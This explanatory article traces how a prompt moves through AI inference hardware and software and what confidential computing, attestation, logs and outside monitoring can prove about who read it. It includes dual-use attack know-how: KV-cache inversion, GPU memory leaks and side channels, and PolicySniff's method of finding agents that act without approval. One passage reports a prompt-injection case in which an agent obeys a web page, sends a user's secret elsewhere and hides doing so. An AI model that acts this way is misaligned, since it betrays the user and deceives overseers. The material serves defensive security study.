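# Verifying how data moves through the hardware and software that run AI models

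## The route of a prompt through an AI server

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run it on somebody else's computer. The text they send, called the prompt, travels over the internet to a data centre, where it passes through several layers of software to one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic. At most points along the way, whoever controls the machine can read the prompt or data from which it can be rebuilt. Verifying how data moves through such a system means obtaining evidence of where a prompt went and who could read it, without having to trust the company that runs the machine. Much of this branch of computer security relies on confidential computing, a set of techniques that use processor features to lock the machine's owner out of part of its memory.

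A data path is any route by which prompts, outputs, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or data derived from them move between components of a server or leave it. The operator is whoever controls the server, whether the cloud company or AI provider, its staff, or an intruder who has taken over its software. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the data owner, the model owner and the provider of the computers, each of whom may want to keep something from the other two.

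In a hypothetical example, a clinic pastes a specialist's letter about a patient into an AI service and asks for a plain-language summary. The letter is 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 English words and 9 kB of text. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The server that receives the letter is an ordinary one with no special protection.

### From the clinic to the inference server

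The clinic's browser first opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS relies on three cryptographic tools that come up throughout the subject.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Changing a single comma in a file changes its hash completely, so anyone who knows the right hash can tell whether a copy is intact.

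A digital signature ties a piece of data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature over the data (in practice, over its hash), and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The clinic's browser uses signatures to confirm that it has reached the provider's server.

Authenticated encryption scrambles the data with a secret key and attaches a short code, called an integrity tag, computed with the same key. The recipient recomputes the tag before accepting the message, and if even one bit has changed on the way, the two tags do not match. An eavesdropper therefore cannot read the message or alter it unnoticed. The usual version is AES-GCM, which confidential GPUs also use.

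This protection ends at the first machine that holds the key to the connection, which may not be the machine that runs the model or even belong to the AI company. For requests to its US and EU regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt the traffic inside the chosen region. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the client encrypts the prompt so that only a protected area of the server running the model can decrypt it. The clinic's letter is not encrypted this way, so it continues as plaintext, readable without a key.

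The prompt next reaches a gateway, a program that checks the customer's account and quota and forwards the request to a machine with room for it. Some gateways belong to third parties that offer one address for many AI providers. TLS usually ends at such a gateway, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), so its operator sees prompts, responses and login credentials. The same paper cites a measurement of 428 such commodity routers. Some injected malicious code into the replies, some used credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one moved money out of a wallet that the researchers controlled. A large provider's own gateway has the same technical opportunity, but these were cheap intermediaries, so we can infer little else about it from them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) traces the attacks to the plaintext that such a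 router holds, and proposes running the router inside a protected area.

The request then reaches the inference server, the program that passes input to the model. Its tokenizer splits the letter into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary, producing a list of 2,000 integers. The operator has the vocabulary, so it can immediately turn the list back into the letter.

### From main memory to the GPU and back

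To reach the GPU, the inference server calls a runtime library (part of the CUDA toolkit on NVIDIA hardware), which runs with the privileges of a normal program and translates requests for calculations into GPU commands. Below the library is the kernel driver, a part of the operating system with direct access to the hardware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced these layers on NVIDIA's H100 GPU by instrumenting the drivers, and found that data travels between processor and GPU along several paths, each with its own format and mechanism. At this stage, the token numbers on an ordinary server are in plain buffers in main memory.

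All of this runs on the host, meaning the machine's own operating system and hypervisor. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Cloud companies use it to rent a single server to several customers, or co-tenants, at once. The hypervisor allocates memory to each virtual machine and, on an ordinary server, can also read that memory without the customer noticing. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open design for protected AI services, lists the hypervisor, the host's kernel, the telemetry pipeline (which collects performance data) and the administrators' interfaces as lying between the prompt and the model, and any one of them is enough to expose the data.

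*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a paper from the company Confidential.ai, adds other tenants and anyone with physical access to the list of possible readers. A tenant has no ordinary way to read a neighbour's memory and would first have to break out of its own virtual machine.

The token numbers reach the GPU over the PCIe bus, which connects the main processor to add-in devices. They move by direct memory access (DMA), in which the driver supplies the addresses and a device reads and writes main memory while the processor does other work. DMA is fast, but a device with the wrong permissions could read memory unrelated to its task. Gu and colleagues treat the bus as untrusted because a person who controls the host can watch or alter what crosses it. They also cite earlier work that reconstructed whole deep-learning models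 by snooping on memory and PCIe buses.

In GPU memory the letter grows enormously. The model passes every token through a stack of layers, 80 in this example. In each layer an operation known as attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and for this the model computes two lists of numbers per token, a key (used to decide how relevant the token is) and a value (what it contributes). Every later token needs these lists again, so the server keeps them in what engineers call the KV cache. Suppose each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are parallel copies of the operation, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The cache then needs

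2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token,

where the first 2 stands for key and value. For 2,000 tokens that makes 655,360,000 bytes, or about 655 MB, some seventy thousand times the size of the letter. Asad and Grunseid put the usable memory of NVIDIA's B200 GPU at 183 GB, so it could hold fewer than 280 such letters even if the model's weights took up no room at all. Providers therefore have a strong reason to move caches elsewhere.

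The GPU has to work on plaintext because homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating directly on encrypted data, is too slow. The fastest speed *OpenPcc* gives for it on a language model is about 0.2 tokens per second, at which a 400-token summary would take over half an hour. The GPU's memory chips are hard to read from outside because they share a sealed package with the processor, and Gu and colleagues note that probing them would probably destroy the silicon. But the operator doesn't need to probe them, because the driver already has access to the memory.

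Large models do not fit on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs and on eight. In such a set-up, the GPUs exchange intermediate results over fast links (NVLink on NVIDIA machines) throughout the calculation. The reply then returns by the same route as the letter, one token at a time. After each step, a single token number crosses the PCIe bus into main memory, the inference server turns it into text, and the gateway sends the text to the clinic.

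An AI provider may keep a prompt after it has returned the reply. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs to keep them to protect its services. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", but OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models and customers after written notice. A clinic or other customer with a healthcare agreement can have its content kept in encrypted logs that staff review only if the law requires it.

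Caches also keep data after a request ends. When a later request begins with the same text, the server can reuse the stored keys and values, and OpenAI discounts the reused tokens by up to 95%. Caching requires at least 1,024 tokens, so the clinic's letter qualifies, and on GPT-5.6 and later models the entry can be reused for at least 30 minutes. OpenAI may hold the encrypted cache on storage attached to the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud and says that customer subscriptions don't share caches. If a provider does let customers share a cache, *CachePrune* (2026) warns that one customer can test guesses about another's prompt by watching for faster replies.

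The table gives the position on an ordinary server.

| Stop | Form of the letter | Plaintext? | Operator | Co-tenant | Person with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web connection | Encrypted text | No | No | No | No |
| End of the connection; gateway | Text in main memory | Yes | Yes, including any contractor that runs this stop | Only after breaking out of its virtual machine | Yes, by tapping main memory |
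| Inference server and tokenizer | Text, then 2,000 token numbers | Yes | Yes | As above | As above |
| Runtime library and kernel driver | Token numbers and GPU commands in memory buffers | Yes | Yes | As above | As above |
| Host system | Everything in main memory | Yes | Yes | As above | As above |
| PCIe bus | Token numbers in, one token number out per step | Yes | Yes | No, unless it controls the host | Yes, with a probe on the bus |
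| GPU memory | Intermediate results and a 655 MB KV cache | Yes | Yes, through the driver or hypervisor | Only if customers share the GPU and its isolation fails | Only by opening the chip package |
| Links between GPUs | Intermediate results | Yes | Yes, by controlling the GPUs | No, unless it controls the host | Possible, with specialist equipment |
| Logs and stored caches | Text in logs; keys and values in caches | Depends on the provider | Yes, if it holds the key | Not directly; timing may confirm guesses | Yes, from a stolen disk without encryption |

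### Why derived data needs the same protection

OpenAI points out that its cache holds keys and values, "not the tokens themselves". This offers less privacy than it might seem to, because someone with the cache and the model can often recover the tokens.

An attacker with a copy of the model can recover a prompt from a stolen cache one token at a time, because the keys and values at any position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, computes the keys and values each would produce, and keeps the one that matches the cache. The attacker then does the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering the clinic's letter takes at most 200 million trials, whereas guessing the whole letter at once would be infeasible.

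In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the attacker had the server's model weights and had calibrated the attack on known inputs, the rebuilt text scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap on which 1 is a perfect copy. The attack needed only one layer's cache, which is about 8 MB in the clinic's case.

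The attack depends on having the right model. It failed completely with weights from an unrelated model. With the public base version of a model that its developer had since fine-tuned, the calibrated attack reached 0.87 from the first layer but only 0.12 from the middle one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the attack as still highly effective. Someone who steals only the cache of a secret model may therefore be unable to carry out the attack. The operator usually has the weights and doesn't face this problem. Luo and colleagues also report that services almost always process and store these caches unencrypted, for speed. OpenAI's encrypted storage is an exception, although any server that reuses a cache must be able to decrypt it.

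There is a theoretical reason to expect the same of other intermediate results. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this type, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Its algorithm reconstructs the exact prompt from the states of all tokens at one layer. The last token's state alone also determines the prompt in principle, but the paper offers no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation. The proof does not cover quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits, which providers commonly use to save memory. Rounding could make two prompts produce the same state, but that would be far from enough to protect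 the typical prompt. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studies models that replace some of the cache with a compressed running state, and what an observer with only a partial, noisy view of that state can learn.

A promise to delete the letter therefore gives the clinic little protection if the cache survives. *OpenPcc* takes the strict position that a service must wipe the cache before the reply leaves the machine, which also means giving up the discount for reusing it.

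### Shutting the operator out

Confidential computing mainly aims to limit the operator's access, shown in the operator's column of the table. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates so that the host cannot read or alter what runs inside. The processor normally encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps the keys in hardware, out of the hypervisor's reach. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software loaded into it, which a remote customer can check.

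A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts each CVM's data with its own temporary key before writing it to main memory, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets ciphertext. The hypervisor can still refuse to run the machine, since these systems don't guarantee availability. Existing programs run in a CVM with little change, which is a large part of the appeal.

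A device that could use DMA to reach the CVM's memory would defeat the CVM's purpose, so the CVM encrypts the data it sends and places it in a staging buffer, a piece of memory outside the TEE where the device collects it. This is enough for a network card, but a GPU has to decrypt the data and compute on it, so the protection must extend to the GPU. Confidential GPUs have a mode that does this.

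The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work as claimed for the protection to hold. "Trusted" means relied upon, whether or not that reliance is deserved. For the clinic's letter in a CVM with a confidential GPU, the TCB includes the processor and its firmware, the operating system inside the CVM, the GPU driver and runtime library, the inference server, and the GPU and its firmware. A flaw in any of these can expose the letter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that treating a whole virtual machine as the TEE includes an operating system and services that a leaner design could leave out. Gu and colleagues note that the CVM has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but most of the components that make its GPUs confidential remain closed source.

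## What it means to verify a data path

Suppose the clinic's AI provider moves its model into a CVM with a confidential GPU and announces that patients' letters are now private. "Private" can cover four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Four claims about one letter

Confidentiality concerns who could read the letter, and integrity concerns whether anyone altered the letter or the reply. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, similarly defines confidentiality as stopping unauthorized viewing and integrity as preventing or detecting unauthorized changes. Correctness means that the promised model produced the reply. Transparency means that someone outside the company can check the other claims.

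Encryption without an integrity tag keeps data confidential but doesn't detect tampering. AES-GCM combines each bit of a message with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted text. If a system left out the tag, an attacker who correctly guessed that a letter prescribed 5 mg of a drug, and where the 5 appeared, could change it to a 9 by flipping two bits, without being able to read the rest.

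Integrity does not guarantee correctness. The letter and the reply may both travel unaltered even though a smaller, cheaper model than promised wrote the reply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, lists lying about which model is running among the things a hostile provider can do. Correctness does not guarantee confidentiality either. The ordinary server described earlier may run exactly the promised model while its operator reads every letter.

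A system can log every request it sends and still leak a secret, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated with made-up data. A user gave a secret to an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser) and told it not to pass the secret on. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address and not to mention doing so. The agent obeyed, and its answer contained only the opening hours. But the user could find the secret in the system's tamper-evident log, because the system had to record every outgoing request there before sending it.

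### Why "nowhere else" is harder to show than "here"

The clinic knows from the reply alone that its letter reached a model, because the reply summarizes the letter. To show that the letter went nowhere else, the clinic would have to rule out every other path, including logs, backups, performance monitoring and contractors, for as long as a copy might exist. Copying doesn't change the original, so the clinic can't detect a copy by examining the letter or the reply.

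No observer sees all of these paths. The clinic sees its own connection. The cloud company sees its own machines and network, but not a contractor's. Even the operator may be mistaken about where data goes. Novita, a company that hosts AI models, admitted in November 2026 that a routing error had sent some requests for a MiniMax model to MiniMax itself from 28 May to 11 November, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*. Anyone at Novita who didn't know about the error could have told customers in good faith that their prompts had not been sent elsewhere.

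### Five kinds of support

A contract is the cheapest form of assurance. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls its zero-data-retention option "a clear promise", with an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for review and reporting. Such a promise lets the clinic sue and gives the provider a reason to be careful, but only if a breach comes to light. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's protected AI service, acknowledges that outside researchers generally cannot verify a promise not to log data, and that the provider often can't reliably enforce it either. A new release may add logging by accident, or an engineer may record thousands of requests while fixing a fault. Contracts can also state openly that data will be kept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system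 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

An auditor can look inside the company, which the clinic cannot, and OpenAI tells business customers that independent auditors have validated its testing and monitoring. But a certificate usually covers procedures over a past period, and the software may change the week after. Confidential computing also lacks its own certificate. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, had no profile covering secure remote execution. The AI company Cohere wants auditors to examine code as well as procedures. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans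 to publish its serving software to let auditors check that it doesn't log, export or leak data.

The operator's own logs are more specific, since they can list individual transfers, but the operator may fail to record a transfer or may tamper with its records. Shiina and colleagues note that an operator could also replay an old, valid copy of the log or show different logs to different readers. In their design, software in a TEE must record the exact data, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that runs in a second TEE, and wait for confirmation before sending anything. The ledger numbers each user's entries consecutively. When a user asks for the records, the ledger signs the latest number together with a random value that the user has just supplied. A gap in the numbers exposes a deletion, the random value exposes an old copy, and a fixed key ties the software to one ledger. In a test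 with 13,402 tool requests, every request seen at the receiving end matched an entry. That is good evidence for tool calls, but the design excludes side channels and assumes that the inference server does not communicate outside the service. It also relies on TEEs, so it cannot replace them.

Outsiders can monitor a data path without the operator's cooperation. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security firm Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing planted passwords, keys and web links. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore put each secret in a single request to a single provider, so any use of it proved that somebody had read that prompt. Attackers used hundreds of the planted keys, which the researchers traced to breaches at at least three hosting companies. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the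 links from about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention". An automatic scanner could open a link within seconds, so this does not prove that the laboratory kept the prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports visits to links months after the only request that contained them, which is much stronger evidence of retention.

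This kind of monitoring detects only readers who try a planted key. Suppose a thief tries the planted key in one of every thousand prompts, at random. After copying 1,000 such prompts, the thief has a (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37% chance of having tried none, and after 10,000 the chance is about 0.005%. A reader who files the prompts away and never tries a key will go undetected however many the researchers send. Finding nothing is therefore evidence that no careless thief is copying the prompts, but it does very little to rule out a patient one.

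The fifth approach makes data copied along other paths useless, so those paths don't have to be watched. The clinic's computer encrypts the letter, so that a copy is unreadable without the key, and checks which software holds the key. Verification then has to cover one key and one body of software instead of countless paths. In Apple's service, the user's device encrypts each request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public transparency log. The machines that route the request could record all of it but would have only ciphertext. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies the idea to model weights, with a key service that releases the decryption key only after a machine passes attestation. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, notes that smaller providers such as Phala and NEAR AI already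 sell such services and that OpenAI said in November that it was testing one.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such mechanisms give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. ANSSI, however, considers them too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, and advises customers who distrust their cloud company to switch to another or use their own physically secured hardware. Both could be right, because Tetali compares the mechanisms with policy alone, while ANSSI compares them with hardware the customer controls.

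| Support | What the clinic relies on | What can come to light | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The provider's word and the courts | Nothing by itself | Any breach that nobody reports |
| Audit certificate | The auditor's skill and independence | Bad practice within the audit's scope | Later changes; paths outside the scope |
| Operator's log | A complete and unaltered record | Transfers in the log | Transfers that the operator left out or erased |
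| Outside monitoring | Readers who take the bait | Use of a planted secret | Readers who do nothing visible |
| Encryption and attestation | The hardware, the keys and a review of the software | Software that differs from the published version | Leaks by software that matches; successful attacks on the hardware |

### An argument in six premises

Encryption and attestation support the claim that only the named software could read the letter. The claim follows from six premises, each of which could fail independently and leave the claim unsupported.

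1. Other users and network watchers cannot read along. Without this, the operator may be locked out while another customer on the same GPU works out part of the letter, for instance from a shared cache.
2. Every path across untrusted parts is encrypted and checked. Otherwise the host can copy the token numbers as they cross the PCIe bus, or change them unnoticed if the system encrypts them but skips the integrity check.
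3. The hardware is genuine and known software was loaded. ANSSI points out that both halves matter, because the hypervisor can read the right program if it runs outside a TEE, and a tampered program can leak from inside one. Miller reports that a Phala server which attackers breached in the autumn of 2026 was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.
4. The evidence is neither forged nor borrowed. An operator could otherwise show the clinic a valid report from a well-protected machine and send the letter to an ordinary one. By itself, in ANSSI's account, a genuine report establishes only that some TEE, somewhere, produced it.
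5. That software sends the data nowhere else. A program can hold the keys legitimately and still write the letter to a file that the operator can open.
6. The operator cannot infer the content from what stays visible. The host still handles the encrypted messages and can see their size and timing. If those gave away the subject of the letter, the encryption would have protected only its wording.

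Therefore only the named software could read the data.

Together the premises cover the ways someone else could get at the letter, which are to obtain a readable copy or to infer its content from indirect signs. Under premises 3 and 4, the named software on a protected machine holds the keys. Under premises 2 and 5, nobody else gets a readable copy, and premises 1 and 6 address eavesdropping and inference. The argument also assumes that the encryption is sound and that the clinic's own computer is not compromised, which any secure website also depends on.

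The clinic needs all six premises to hold. If it were 95% sure of each one, its confidence in all six together could be anywhere from 70% (100 − 6 × 5) to 95%, depending on how much the possible failures overlap. If the failures were independent, it would be about 74% (0.95^6). This is one reason to distrust the word "confidential" on a product page, which may refer to only one or two premises. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) similarly argues that confidential computing is not a single control and that its benefits depend on how deeply an organization builds it into its network and programs.

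Whether the premises hold also depends on the attacker. ANSSI distinguishes another tenant, a malicious administrator, a person with physical access to the server, and the chip manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so the operator's own data centre can be a weak point even when the software is sound. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) therefore recommends judging a TEE's physical surroundings separately from its attestation. The manufacturer is harder to rule out as an attacker. ANSSI assumes that it does not collude with the cloud company, but in Apple's service they are the same company. Apple has an outside observer monitor its hardware checks, which helps, although customers still depend on Apple's chips and keys. Ansari rates no mechanism for governing AI in use as adequate against a provider with a state's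 resources.

### Two thought experiments

A server with flawless attestation can still save every prompt to a log for its operator. The hardware can be genuine, and every client can confirm that the running program matches the operator's published source code, but that code can include the line that writes the log.

The attestation report is accurate. Integrity and correctness are intact, and so is transparency, because anyone can read the code and find the line. Confidentiality fails only because the software also sends the data elsewhere. Calling the software "approved" doesn't change this, because attestation identifies the program and someone still has to establish what it does. Shiina and colleagues point out more generally that running software in a CVM does not restrict its network traffic or what it writes to disk. Apple addressed this by leaving general-purpose logging out of its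 servers, so that only prespecified records and metrics can leave them.

If the program encrypted the log with a key that never left the TEE, the operator couldn't read it and the letter would stay confidential. If the clinic had agreed to a readable log, the operator would be keeping its promise, but the claim that only the named software could read the letter would still be false.

An honest operator might run the model in a TEE, block its own staff's access and delete each letter after replying, but publish no code and give its clients no attestation. This system provides confidentiality but not transparency, because the clinic has the same evidence it would have from a dishonest company with the same website.

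Probability theory gives a way to express the difference. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Honest and dishonest operators are about equally likely to promise privacy, so a promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a clinic starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the operator is locked out of its data, a promise leaves the odds at roughly 4 to 1. Evidence that a locked-out operator is 20 times as likely to produce as one with access would raise the odds to 80 to 1. Attestation is useful to the extent that an operator without the right hardware and software would struggle to produce it.

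A second honest operator might run an ordinary server and never read the letters. Confidentiality in the sense used here still fails, because the operator could read them. This matters in practice because an intruder who takes over the host gains the operator's access and may use it to read the letters.

An honest operator can also be harmed if it can't prove that it is honest. After the Dragos study, the model router OpenRouter withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models, until they pass validation. Any affected provider that had kept its promise not to retain data lost the status too. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that some of the withdrawals were only precautionary.

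## Leaks to other users of the same hardware and to watchers on the network

The operator of an ordinary server can read the clinic's letter regardless of what anyone else on the machine does. Premise 1 concerns outsiders without that access, such as a tenant whose programs run on the same machine as the AI provider's, another customer of the same AI service, or anyone who can observe the clinic's internet traffic.

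Outsiders can learn about the letter from leftover data or through a side channel. Leftover data is the victim's data that is still in memory when the next program starts using that memory. A side channel is a by-product of computing, such as a delay, that varies with the data, so a spy who measures it can infer something about the letter without reading any of it.

Leftover data and side channels need different protections and different tests. Wiping memory between users removes leftover data, and a simple test can detect any that remains by having one program write a known value and another look for it. Wiping does not close a side channel. For that, the operator has to stop users from sharing the component that causes the delay, or make the delay the same whatever the data. Even if a test finds no side channel, there may be one that the testers did not think to measure.

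### LeftoverLocals: memory that nobody wiped

In 2023 Tyler Sorensen of the security firm Trail of Bits found that GPUs from several manufacturers did not clear one area of memory between programs. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) describe the flaw in *LeftoverLocals* and use it to listen in on another user's chatbot session.

A GPU groups its small processors into compute units. Each unit has a fast scratch area called local memory, where programs keep numbers that they need repeatedly. On an affected GPU, a program that read its local memory before writing anything there got whatever the previous program had left behind. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 65,536 bytes of local memory each, so one run of a spy program could collect

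84 × 65,536 ≈ 5.5 million bytes.

In the demonstration, the spy could read data left over from each of the roughly 33 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, about 181 MB per query.

That is much less than the whole calculation, since the weights and inputs of a single layer can run to hundreds of megabytes. But about 80 MB of the captured data is weights, which is enough for the spy to recognize an openly published model and download it. The input to the last layer is only about 4 KB and fits completely in local memory. By running this input through the downloaded last layer, the spy gets the next token of the victim's reply. Some tokens were repeated, missing or wrong, but the reply was easy to follow.

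The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU at the same time as the victim, with an ordinary user's rights. In Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the researchers tested the attack in a laboratory, on a desktop graphics card. They also replaced one routine in the victim's software, the open-source program llama.cpp, with a better optimized one that kept the whole 4 KB in local memory. They say a more complicated calculation would have worked without this change, but they did not demonstrate it.

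The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. They did not find it on their one Imagination device, but Google later found it on other Imagination GPUs, so a clean result on one device does not rule out the leak across a manufacturer's range. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and the two Intel GPUs tested showed no leak. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, and Trail of Bits suggests this may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

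Manufacturers had 125 days' warning before publication in January 2024. Imagination released a fix in December 2023, and Qualcomm patched some devices. Apple replied three days before publication and confirmed fixes for its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked data when the researchers retested it in January.

AMD took longest to release a fix. Its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears its registers between them. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024 and expects it to slow down machines on which several programs share the GPU. The mode is off by default, so a server with the newest driver may still leak until an administrator turns it on. In the July 2025 version of the bulletin, AMD listed no fixed release for several older data-centre cards and told their owners to contact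 the company. A customer of an AI service cannot see whether the mode is on.

Wiping memory prevents leaks only if no other program can run before the wipe is complete. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs cleared local memory as a separate job after a program had finished, so a spy's program could be queued between the two.

The danger to the clinic depends on who else can run programs on the GPU. A person with only a chat account can't run any. Trail of Bits thought large cloud companies were unlikely to share a GPU between customers without physically dividing it, but it had no conclusive evidence because these companies publish so little about their systems. It observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between Docker containers, which keep programs apart but share one operating system.

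### Side channels between programs on one GPU

A GPU with perfectly wiped memory can still leak information through its caches, which are small, fast stores for recently used data. If the victim's data pushes the spy's data out of a cache that both use, the spy's next read of that data takes longer, and the spy learns that the victim used that part of the cache.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) applied this to sparse attention in *SPARLEAK*. Sparse attention speeds up models on long texts by having each token draw only on the most relevant earlier tokens, for example the top tenth. The relevant tokens depend on the text, so different texts make the GPU fetch different parts of the KV cache.

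Suppose the clinic's service puts the same 2,000 tokens of published instructions in front of every letter. The model draws on different parts of those instructions for a letter about asthma than for one about obesity. The spy sees only which pages of memory the GPU fetches. The clinic's cache uses 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, so a page of 65,536 bytes would cover 16 tokens. The spy trains a classifier on its own queries beforehand to interpret the pattern.

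In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the spy identified attributes of the user's query with an average accuracy of 90.9% and recovered 87.3% of the tokens in the replies. It identified the illness in a medical query, out of 60 possibilities, with an accuracy of 80.5% to 98.8%, depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

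The figure for replies was measured with the spy choosing among candidate tokens collected in advance from the same kind of task, not among all the tokens the model knows. The medical queries came from templates filled in with values from a dataset, so they were more regular than real letters. The attacker must run a program on the same undivided GPU and know the fixed instructions. Preparation took 13 to 20 hours of computing per model for recovering replies, but only about one hour for inferring attributes. All the measurements come from a single NVIDIA L20 GPU under the researchers' control, so they don't show how well the attack would work in a busy commercial cloud. The spying slowed the victim by less than 8%, which an operator could easily take for normal variation.

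Defences against this attack reduce the benefit of sparse attention. Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the selected tokens with random ones, and the attack's average success on one model fell from 90% to 73%. But the model's score on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, fell from 0.48 to 0.16, making the defence impractical. Ordinary attention doesn't produce the pattern because it reads all the tokens, but it is slower on long texts.

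Models that use a mixture of experts have a similar weakness. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the choice of experts depends on the earlier text, including instructions that the server has already cached. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used this to find out whether an AI agent had instructions to ask for approval before consequential actions. An attacker who wants to trick an agent into doing harm would want to know which agents act without asking.

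The spy timed its own small jobs on an NVIDIA A100 GPU while the agent worked on a task. The server ran each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, so the choice of experts affected the timing. In the main test, the spy identified the setting with a balanced accuracy of 94.17%, compared with 50% for guessing. It still reached 88.82% on tasks where both settings lead to the same decision, so the agent's behaviour did not reveal the setting.

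At these accuracy rates, a search for rare cases could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one agent in a hundred acts without asking and that the method is right 94% of the time for both settings. Among 10,000 agents, it would correctly flag 94 of the 100 that don't ask and wrongly flag 594 of the 9,900 that do. Only about one in seven flagged agents would be one that acts without asking.

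The conditions also favoured the attacker. Fu and colleagues used their own agents on research testbeds, the spy had rehearsed the exact task under both settings on the same GPU, and no third program was running on it. The spying raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice.

### Leaks across partitions and between GPUs

Cloud companies can keep customers' programs separate with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, which splits one GPU into partitions, each with its own processors and memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a leak across these partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module.

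The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each stretch of main memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. All the partitions share one set of 256 counters and one driver. The spy reads its own data often enough to trigger a move, then times it. The move takes longer if another customer's program is keeping the driver busy, so the pattern of delays reveals something about that program.

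The spy could use these delays to tell which of 20 language models its neighbour was running, with about 94% accuracy. When the researchers trained the classifier on one GH200 and tested it on another at a different provider, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. The spy also estimated how many tokens the neighbour's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The researchers tested this estimate with 20 prompts to a single small model that handled one request at a time. A commercial server usually handles many requests together, which would make it harder to separate the lengths of individual requests.

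The attacker needs ordinary user rights and a partition of the GPU that the victim is using. The researchers ran most of the experiments on CloudLab, a research testbed, and repeated some on a machine from the commercial provider Lambda. In both places, they controlled the attacker and the victim.

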